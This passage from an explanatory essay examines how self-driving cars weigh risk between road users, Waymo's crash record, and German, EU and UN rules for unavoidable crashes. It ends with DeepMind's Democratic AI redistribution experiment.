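Besides the average risk and the gaps between people's risks, the planner's cost function has two terms that concern the cyclist. One penalises the greatest harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely. This term is the same for paths A and B, because the worst possible outcome on both is a harm of 0.5 to the cyclist. It tends to slow the car down, since a slower collision does less harm.

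The other term, responsibility, reduces the weight on the risk to people who created the danger themselves, for example by breaking a traffic rule, though never to zero. It also slightly reduces the weight on drivers' risk because they bring a heavy vehicle onto the road. Suppose the cyclist in the example has ridden through a red light and the planner counts only half of the cyclist's risk. With the harm at 0.7, the total becomes 0.0016 for path A and 0.0021 for path B, so the car goes back to passing close to the cyclist. Visitors to the Moral Machine also favoured people who obeyed the law, but many readers will find it harsh to give a careless cyclist less room. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software cannot distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing an attacker.

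The researchers compared their planner with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to the car itself, and a standard planner, which did not account for risk, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most risks were close to zero under all three planners.

Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard planner did. The car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other people faced significantly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The selfish planner therefore put other people in more danger with very little benefit to its passengers.

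The simulated crashes support this less clearly. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this to the small number of crashes and to errors in their risk estimates. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers had to leave out the responsibility term.

They gave all the remaining principles equal weight, only as an example. They think the real weights should come from a social consensus among all road users, and propose user studies as the next step. Public preferences could therefore be used directly in planning, but the useful question would be how much extra risk a passenger should accept to reduce a cyclist's risk, a question that was not part of the Moral Machine.

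Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have calculated that it has left enough room, but the other driver doesn't know that and might react badly. In one of their simulations, a car merging into a line of traffic accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they could not.

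They also found that when the planner factored in only other people's risk, the combined risk was higher than under either alternative, because the car took on so much danger itself. The results were best when the planner factored in both the car's own risk and other people's.

### Putting a price on what the car cannot see

In the example with the cyclist, the car knows all the probabilities and makes one decision. Heather Roff argues in the Brookings analysis that real driving is better described by a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions made with incomplete information. The software holds a belief about the road, which is a probability for each state the road might be in. For each possible action, it estimates where the action would lead and adds up the rewards and penalties it expects over time, counting later ones for less. This expected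 total is its value function, and the software takes the action with the highest total. It then observes what has happened, updates its belief and starts again.

Suppose the car is approaching a parked van, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a child will run out from behind it and the car will injure the child. Slowing down would prevent the injury but delay the car by two seconds. The car will slow down only if the penalty for an injury is equivalent to more than 2 × 100,000 seconds of delay, or about 56 hours. If an engineer sets the penalty at 40 hours, the car won't slow down for parked vans like this one, even though the engineer may never have considered that situation.

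Roff thinks these choices matter far more than trolley problems. A learning system can handle a crash dilemma only if its engineers have trained it on many similar cases and specified the right answer to each. Philosophers have not agreed on the answers, and Roff, like LaCroix, does not think surveys can supply them. Even the method an engineer uses to trade off conflicting goals, such as comfort and saving energy, favours some kinds of behaviour over others.

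She is right about where the moral choices are, but she dismisses the trolley problem too quickly. An engineer still has to decide whether the penalty for hitting five people should be five times the penalty for hitting one, which is close to the question in the switch case. People's answers to that question also carry over to small risks, as Krügel and Uhl found with the car passing roadworks. The victims' ages and occupations carry over less well, and a car's sensors can't reliably detect them anyway.

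Roff also points out that retailers might use self-driving cars to deliver goods to wealthy customers near wealthy shops, while people in poor districts without supermarkets get no deliveries. No cost function for choosing a path would include this unfairness, because the company decides where to operate before any car plans a route.

### Habits learned from human drivers

A car that learns by imitation has no hand-written cost function whose weights a critic could find and object to. Its developers collect recordings of what drivers saw and did next, and train a neural network to predict the driver's action from the scene. Training changes the network whenever its prediction differs from what the driver did, so the network learns to use anything in the scene that helps predict human driving, whether or not it is a good reason to drive that way.

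A network that learns to drive by imitating people can exaggerate their biases as well as copy them. Suppose that drivers in some city stop for 60 percent of the pedestrians waiting to cross in a rich district and 40 percent in a poor one. A network that reproduces these frequencies will make people in the poor district wait longer. A network that always takes the most likely action will stop for everyone in the rich district and nobody in the poor one.

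Nobody in this example chose to treat poor people worse. Each driver made a quick decision about one pedestrian, and the engineers only asked for a network that drives like people. The camera images have no wealth label to delete, but the network could still pick up the difference from the buildings, the parked cars or the pedestrians' clothes. Roff warns that norms like this, which people follow without stating, show up in large datasets and are the hardest to identify and change.

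The same drivers might well reject the pattern if they saw it, since most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore social status.

A company can test for such a bias by changing only the pedestrian or the district in a simulated scene and checking whether the car still stops. If it finds one, it has to decide what the car should do instead. Equal treatment could mean stopping for 40 percent of pedestrians everywhere, or 60 percent, or all of them, and each choice trades pedestrians' time against that of the people queued behind the car. The company therefore still has to choose how much weight to give each group's time, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

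Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The figures on Waymo's safety page cover crashes that injure pedestrians, but not how often the cars give way or to whom.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most detailed public record of any robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same places.

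| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo (or the human driver's car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 55 fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Crashes with injuries were also down by 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists. These figures give no sign that Waymo protects its passengers at other people's expense, but they don't show how the software weighs one person's risk against another's. A fleet that gave its passengers' safety too much weight could produce similar figures if it also made far fewer mistakes than people do.

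The human figures need adjusting to make the comparison fair. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the number of injury crashes by human drivers because people don't report about 32 percent of them to the police. Without this second adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

Critics quoted by Infobae object that the average human-driven car is older and lacks modern safety equipment, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study described on Waymo's page partly addresses this objection by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars led to 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Some drivers of the newer human-driven cars were still drunk or distracted, and Waymo's researchers say they lack the mileage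 data to compare their cars with sober, attentive drivers.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the crash reports that self-driving companies had to send to the government from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figures.

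The result varied between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. A car's own driving evidently affects the first kind of crash more than the second.

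These figures leave out freeways and come from five cities with little snow. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough. About 115 people die on American roads each day, and Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. At that rate, there would be about four deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a firm comparison. The federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to the Arizona newspaper article *Data* (2026). A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off.

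The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. This is reasonable, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody hit, but it would exclude a crash like the one near the Golden Gate Bridge even on an ordinary street. The method is therefore weakest at detecting the risk that an overcautious car creates for people around it. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains more broadly in Infobae's report that summary figures can work as public relations and play down unusual cases and traffic jams.

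Nobody can calculate similar rates for Waymo's competitors. Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

### The child in Santa Monica

The crash that comes closest to testing how a self-driving car handles unavoidable harm happened outside a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. A girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a junction and ran between it and the vehicle in front, into the path of a self-driving Waymo travelling at 17 mph. The Waymo braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

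Waymo said its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before it hit the child, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The company also said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so on Waymo's account, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with an attentive human driving.

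That comparison does not address whether 17 mph was the right speed to begin with. *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (College Towns, 2026) reports, based on a visit to the school, that the limit there is 15 mph when children are present. Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the speed limit.

The difference of 2 mph may have determined whether the car hit her. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (289 − 36). The square of 15 is only 225, so a car starting at 15 mph, with the same braking over the same distance, would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation is rough, and a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out. Still, it suggests that the important choice was how fast to drive before anyone could see her.

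Investigators had no reason to ask whether the car should have hit somebody else instead. None of the other crashes described here raised that question either, although this doesn't prove that it never arises. Waymo's public data include the place, type and outcome of each crash, but not the other paths its software considered. If a Waymo ever swerved away from one person towards another, outsiders would learn where it went and whom it hit, but might not learn why.

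## Official rules for unavoidable crashes

Some governments made rules for crash dilemmas without waiting for one to happen, and Germany was the first. In 2016 the head of its transport ministry (then abbreviated BMVI) appointed a 14-member ethics commission, whose report is BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other members included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the main motoring club and the consumer federation.

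The members heard outside experts and went on test drives, but they don't mention any survey of the public in their account of how they worked. The Moral Machine was still collecting answers when they reported in June 2017, so they never considered its results. Where their rules conflict with public preferences, their reasons come from constitutional law and moral philosophy.

### What the German commission decided

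The report contains 20 rules. Under Rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, for instance by limiting where the cars operate, improving their brakes and making them drive defensively. To that extent, the commission agreed with the engineers who regard crash dilemmas as a distraction. But it also made rules for the crashes that remain, which only partly match the Moral Machine's results.

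| What the Moral Machine's visitors preferred | The commission's position |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Agrees |
| More lives over fewer | Accepts fewer injuries as a general aim, but not sacrificing one person to save others |
| The young over the elderly | Forbids |
| Women over men, fit over less fit people | Forbids |
| People crossing legally over people crossing illegally | No specific rule |
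| Pedestrians over passengers (weakly) | Forbids people who create a traffic risk to sacrifice people who are not involved |

Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. This is where the rules most clearly match public opinion, although visitors to the website spared dogs more often than criminals, and the rule makes no exception for criminals.

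The commission knew that a rule of always sacrificing property could end up hurting more people, for example if a car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill, or damaged property in a way that cut off a whole region's electricity. It kept the rule because engineers could already apply it and because the rule would prevent the most harm in most cases. The commission added that when no person is at risk, cars should protect highly developed animals ahead of ordinary property, because animals can suffer.

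### Personal features and human dignity

Rule 9 forbids any distinction between victims based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It therefore conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the public's three strongest. The rule does not mention social status, but the commission's reasoning would hardly allow a car to favour executives over homeless people.

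That reasoning starts from the guarantee of human dignity in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The commission acknowledged that some lawyers and philosophers dispute this position, but thought lawmakers should follow it.

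The court's argument does not quite fit choices based on age. If a car must hit either a child or a pensioner, steering towards the pensioner does not use the pensioner as an instrument, any more than Foot's tram driver uses the lone workman. A better reason for the rule is equality before the law. A state that approved a preference for the young would be deciding in advance that older citizens' lives count for less, and that decision would affect them every time they crossed a road.

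Surveys that offered equal treatment as an option showed that rule 9 hardly conflicts with public opinion on gender or social status, but does conflict with many people's views on age. A survey cannot refute the rule, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

The commission also doubted that anyone could write a good rule for choosing between one human life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not to blame. The court knows the details, whereas a programmer has to decide for every case in advance. In Rule 8, the commission therefore stated that nobody can program such decisions in a way that is beyond ethical question, and recommended that an independent public agency study real accidents and share the lessons.

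*World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, TUM's interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". This is a good objection to ranking people, but programmers still make the decision if they write no rule for dilemmas, because the car's ordinary braking and steering software will then determine where it goes.

### The few and the many

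Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciled the two by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but it lowers the risk for everyone, and nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed.

Suppose six people know that a car will have to head toward either five of them on one side of a road or one on the other, but not who will be where. Each person has a 1 in 2 chance of being in its path if the car picks a side at random, but a 1 in 6 chance if it always spares the larger group. All six therefore have reason to want the second rule, including the person who turns out to be alone.

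The commission required that the programming reduce the risk to every road user equally. Real traffic may not meet that condition. A courier who cycles alone all day will usually be the one person and hardly ever among the five. In crashes like this one, always sparing the larger group would raise the courier's chance of being hit from 50% to almost 100%, while making people who travel in groups safer. The vaccination argument is therefore convincing for a population whose members often switch between the smaller and larger groups, but weaker for people who are nearly always in the smaller one.

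The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them. In its report, the commission calls it reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest people, but says that the discussion did not reach a satisfactory conclusion and asks for further research. The public's preference on this question was among the strongest in the survey.

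The commission had similar difficulty with passengers. In its example, an automated car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and can either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. It objected to letting a programmer decide, because even a correct decision would be somebody else's decision about the passenger's life, and a state that prescribed the answer would be paternalistic. This is close to Millar's argument about the tunnel.

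The commission also refused to require passengers to sacrifice themselves. But under rule 9, people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. If the children count as uninvolved, the car may not hit them, even though the passenger has no duty to die for them. The rules do not specify what the car should do in that case.

### From the code to German law

In August 2017 the ministry promised to implement and enforce the guidelines, according to Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017). The binding law came four years later. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), proposed to allow cars without a driver in areas that the authorities have approved, and the law took effect in July 2021. Under the bill, each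 car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design aims to avoid and reduce damage.
- If it cannot avoid damaging one thing or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal features.

According to the explanatory notes, these conditions are meant to reflect the commission's findings and must respect the constitutional rights to dignity and life. The government preferred a general rule because any list of specific dilemmas would be incomplete.

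The three conditions omit the commission's ban on offsetting victims, and none mentions how many people are at risk. A manufacturer could argue that reducing damage means sparing five people instead of one, while a lawyer relying on the hijacking judgment could argue that it does not.

The car also cannot pass the decision to a person. The law requires a human supervisor who can remotely approve unusual manoeuvres, such as crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down vehicle. But the notes exclude sudden problems that arise while the car is moving, which the car has to handle by itself.

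The detailed requirements are in Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance of June 2022 that lawmakers last amended in May 2026. The ordinance adds that if a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not treat protecting those other people as less important.

A rule that gives everyone equal importance outlaws cars that put their passengers first, which respondents in 2015 said they were more likely to buy. It does not require the kind of car that many of them considered most moral, because several ways of choosing give everyone equal importance.

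The ordinance requires a car to avoid collisions by emergency braking where it can, or by swerving if this endangers nobody else. A car that brakes in its lane instead of swerving towards a bystander therefore seems to comply, and most participants in the experiments by Meder and colleagues also wanted cars to do this. The ordinance also requires cars to adapt their speed near schools, which can make collisions with children less likely without ranking a child above an adult.

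### Europe's move from dilemmas to risk

In September 2020 the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by independent experts with 20 recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness and related subjects (AIhub, *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, 2020). Its first-named author, Jean-François Bonnefon, had helped create the Moral Machine, but the report did not propose that cars follow the Moral Machine's rankings.

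They thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They thought its behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from how the car distributes risk all the time, provided that this makes roads safer and protects different kinds of road users more equally. For example, a car might leave cyclists extra room because they are more exposed to harm than people in cars.

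This approach avoids most of the conflict between the public and the German code, since a car can distribute risk without knowing anyone's age. It also fits the broad agreement that Krügel and Uhl found across eight countries. But their respondents declined to give cyclists extra priority, so the public may not support more equal protection if it increases total harm.

Two years later, EU law combined the two approaches. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Like the German rules, it forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and it forbids giving people outside the vehicle lower priority than those inside.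 It adds that a car's strategy for avoiding a collision or making it less severe should take account of how vulnerable the people involved are.

Vulnerability and personal characteristics can overlap. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young adult to die from the same impact, so a planner that estimated harm by age would tend to protect the elderly. This is the opposite of what the Moral Machine's visitors preferred, and it might also break the ban. Geisslinger and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving age out of their harm estimates. A planner that treats every pedestrian as more vulnerable than someone in a car should also avoid it.

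### Countries that regulate overall safety

Other official rules focus on the safety of the whole system. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle standards.

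UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, record safety data and keep monitoring performance on the road. The vehicles must drive at least as safely as a competent human. None of the listed requirements covers whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable.

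According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained in March 2026 that the rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators and industry met in October to discuss how to apply the new rules, and the site says these workshops may also lead to proposed amendments. A ban on ranking victims could still enter the rules through such an amendment, though China, the European Union and the United States would probably find it easier to agree on a safety standard than on an ethical code.

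Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Act has no rule about choosing between victims, so any such rule would have to come from the statement or from later regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. China's science ministry published ethics guidance for research on driving automation in 2025. That guidance is advisory, whereas cars that break the German or EU rules should not get approval.

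Italy's government approved a draft highway code on 13 October 2026. Giornale di Brescia's *Se il volante passa all’intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?*, an opinion article by Marco Tedoldi, explains that the draft recognises self-driving vehicles for the first time. The draft also creates the role of a human "controller", who must intervene in emergencies and is responsible for the vehicle even while it drives itself.

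Tedoldi objects that naming the person held responsible for an accident does not settle who may choose the car's principles beforehand. He is right, and a controller can do little in the last half-second before a crash. But Italy already has some rules for that choice, because the EU regulation applies there too, including its ban on weighting people by personal characteristics.

### What a manufacturer has to show

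The EU regulation calls for manufacturers to show that a vehicle creates no more overall risk than a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. As an example, it suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it. At an average speed of 20 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would have taken about 13.6 million hours, so the suggested limit would allow one or two deaths.

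A figure like this cannot show whether a car ranks its victims. Two fleets could have the same death rate even if one always spared the young and the other ignored age. The official guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), explains the safety limit at length but does not explain the paragraph that bans weighting.

In Germany the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets the legal conditions, including the condition on personal features. It must also submit a safety concept, a description of how the car works and a catalogue of test scenarios. The Federal Motor Transport Authority checks these documents and can demand access to the software and algorithms. However, according to the notes to the 2021 bill, if the authority cannot yet test a technical requirement, the manufacturer's declaration will be enough for a transitional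 period.

An inspector can check a hand-written cost function for a term that depends on age or gender, but can't do the same with a neural network that has picked up a bias from human drivers. It is also unclear whether such a network breaks the law, because the German bill and the EU regulation both forbid a system to "provide for" weighting, a phrase that might cover only what its designers intended.

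Liability gives manufacturers their own reason to avoid ranking people. The German commission regarded every killing by a self-driving car as a wrong, even if it saved other lives. But it compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags, which occasionally kill someone. A manufacturer is not liable for such a death if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise the risk. A company that had programmed its cars to spare the young would find this defence harder to use if one of them killed an elderly pedestrian, because it had decided in advance who should bear the risk.

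The EU regulation requires a car to record when an emergency manoeuvre began, whether it detected a collision, where it was and which version of the software it was running. The German bill adds data such as speed and acceleration. Neither list includes the other paths the car considered or how it scored them, so investigators would have to rerun the crash in a simulator with a pedestrian of a different age to find out whether the pedestrian's age had affected the outcome.

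## Laboratory tests of machines that learn which rules people vote for

Germany and the European Union made their rules for unavoidable crashes without a public vote. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, let people vote on rules for a much simpler problem, how to share out money. In the Democratic AI project, they trained a machine to design a redistribution mechanism (a rule for dividing what a group has earned together), and the people who played under this mechanism voted on it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, report that the machine's mechanism won more votes than three well-known principles of fair division, and more than human referees who were paid for every vote.

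Players in this experiment tried two rules themselves and then voted for one, with real money at stake, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine judged what should happen to strangers. The players' votes are better evidence of which rules people will accept, but only for the situation the players were in.

### The investment game

Four strangers play together online for ten rounds. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller or equal amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent, and the redistribution mechanism divides it. The researchers compared the machine's mechanism with three others:

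- Under strict egalitarian division, everyone gets a quarter of the fund.
- Under libertarian division, everyone gets back 1.6 times what they contributed.
- Under liberal egalitarian division, shares depend on the fraction of their coins that people contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 4 earns as much as giving 5 out of 10.

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins, the others have 4 each, and they contribute 10, 4, 2 and 0. The 16 coins grow to 25.6. The players gave fractions of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 of their coins, which add up to 2.5, so under liberal egalitarian division each player who gave everything gets 25.6 ÷ 2.5, or about 10.2 coins.

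| Player | Coins | Contributes | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player | 10 | 10 | 6.4 | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| Player 3 | 4 | 2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Player 4 | 4 | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |

Players also keep whatever they did not contribute, so under strict egalitarian division player 4 finishes the round with 10.4 coins, while the rich player, who gave everything, finishes with 6.4.

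If the rich player had kept all 10 coins, the fund would have grown to only 9.6. The rich player would have finished with 12.4 coins under strict egalitarian division and 10 under libertarian or liberal egalitarian division. Contributing everything therefore costs the rich player 6 coins under strict egalitarian division, but earns 6 under libertarian division and only about 0.2 under liberal egalitarian division.

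Real players behaved much as these figures would predict. In the first experiment, with 756 people, contributions fell over the ten rounds under strict egalitarian division. Under libertarian division, the rich player contributed more as the game went on, but the players ended up very unequal. Under liberal egalitarian division, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat. A popular mechanism has to keep the rich player contributing without letting that player take most of the money.

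### Training a mechanism to win votes

The researchers could not let a machine learn by playing millions of games with people, so they built simulated players. The training had four steps:

1. They recorded about 4,000 people playing pilot versions of the game under various mechanisms.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people by predicting how many coins a player would contribute next. They also gave the simulated players a formula for voting.
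3. They trained another neural network to divide the fund by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Its score was the number of votes from the simulated players. The network played more than five million simulated games.
4. They tested the resulting mechanism on new people, added the new data to the old, and repeated the process.

The voting formula depends on payouts relative to endowments (the coins a player receives each round), because these best predicted votes in the pilot games. Write d for the difference between two mechanisms in a player's total payout, divided by the player's endowment. The probability of voting for the mechanism that pays more is

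1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)).

Suppose mechanism A pays a player 2 coins more than mechanism B over a whole game. If the player receives 4 coins a round, d is 0.5 and the probability of a vote for A is 67 percent. If the player receives 10 coins a round, d is 0.2 and the probability is 57 percent. A machine trained to win votes can therefore expect more votes from giving those 2 coins to a poorer player.

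The researchers also needed an opponent for the machine, so they created a family of mechanisms with two settings. One controls how far a player's payout depends on that player's own contribution, and the other controls whether contributions count in coins or as a fraction of the endowment. Strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian division all belong to this family. A simulated tournament produced no majority cycles, and liberal egalitarian division won it, so the researchers trained the machine against that mechanism.

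Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, said in a 2022 University of Exeter statement that the AI found its policies only by learning to maximise human votes. This is true of the final training step, but people had already chosen the game, the opponent and the voting formula.

### How people voted

In the main experiment, 2,508 new players played ten practice rounds with equal sharing. They then played ten rounds under the machine's mechanism and ten under a rival mechanism, in random order, and knew the two only as referees A and B. Finally, they voted for the referee they wanted in four more paid rounds.

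The probability of playing the last rounds under a mechanism equalled its share of the four votes, so a mechanism that lost by three votes to one still had a 25 percent chance of being used. The researchers describe this as a majority election, but the voting rule is random dictatorship, which gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly.

The table shows the share of votes for the machine's mechanism. The columns for particular endowments come from the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).

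| Rival | All games | Most unequal games (10, 2, 2, 2) | Equal games (10, 10, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% | 57% | 71% |
| Libertarian | 61% | 62% | 60% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% | 44% | 65% |
| Mechanism trained on selfish simulated players | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The machine beat liberal egalitarian division, its strongest rival, mainly in games where everyone had 10 coins and there was no inequality to correct. In those games, liberal egalitarian and libertarian division are the same rule, because each coin is the same fraction of everyone's endowment. The machine's published share of the vote is 54.5 percent, although the votes in the preprint's breakdown come to 53.8 percent. Without the equal-endowment games, its share falls to 50.9 percent, which is practically a tie.

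*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers, suggests how the machine won the votes in those games. When players started with equal endowments, it gave generous contributors more than libertarian division would have, which presumably helped players learn sooner that contributing pays. If this explains the votes, the machine's advantage might fade once people had lived with a rule for years, because they would already know how to respond to it.

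The last row of the table shows a test of whether the machine needed to learn from people. The researchers trained a second mechanism on simulated players that tried to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this mechanism paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone earned less. Overall, 57 percent of the 736 participants preferred the mechanism trained on imitations of real people.

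The researchers also recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, 62.4 percent of the new players preferred the machine to the referees. The referees could remember what each player had done in earlier rounds, which the machine could not, but they had played only a few practice games. The experiment therefore shows that the machine could beat briefly trained amateurs, but not that it could beat experts on taxation. The comparison was otherwise careful. For example, the researchers delayed the machine's decisions so that players would not prefer it just for being faster.

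### The rule the machine found

The machine used only data from the current round, so the researchers could chart how it would divide the fund for any set of contributions. Its rule was close to liberal egalitarian division, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

In the example above, player 3 contributed 2 coins out of 4. If player 3 had contributed only 1, liberal egalitarian division would still have paid about 2.7 coins, while the machine's mechanism would have paid almost nothing. The machine's mechanism therefore gives everyone a strong reason to contribute at least half. Human referees were less willing to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of their few coins.

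Koster and colleagues think the learned mechanism combines ideas from across the political spectrum, since it compensates people who start with less but penalises those who contribute little. They conclude that people in social dilemmas prefer mechanisms that punish free riders.

The votes do not show that players considered this rule just. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, including which was fairer and which would be better for them personally. Their answer about personal benefit was by far the strongest predictor of their votes, although fairness also mattered. In the 2015 surveys about self-driving cars, many people approved of cars that they did not want to buy. A vote in the investment game is more like deciding to buy such a car than like approving of it.

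### From a game to a government

Press coverage overstated what the experiment showed. Vice's *Google’s ‘Democratic AI’ Is Better at Redistributing Wealth Than America* compared a four-player game with a country, a reading the researchers had explicitly rejected. They call Democratic AI a research method, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere", and would leave real policy decisions to elected representatives.

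Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object even to calling the project democratic. They regard it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that the name reduces democracy to finding the most popular policy. They describe three theories of democracy that include much more. Joseph Schumpeter emphasised competitive elections for leaders who then have to govern, Robert Dahl the organisations through which groups make themselves heard, and Jürgen Habermas public argument, in which people may change their minds. They also cite Chantal Mouffe, who holds that some political conflicts cannot and should not be reconciled.

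Part of this dispute is about a word, and the researchers could have avoided it by choosing another. The more serious objection is that the method takes people's preferences as given. Players could not talk to each other, suggest a third mechanism or organise a campaign. They learned from ten rounds with each mechanism, which is more experience than most voters get before an election, but they did not have to justify their votes to anyone. Sætra and colleagues fear that spreading such methods without debate would leave power with the companies that own the data and computers.

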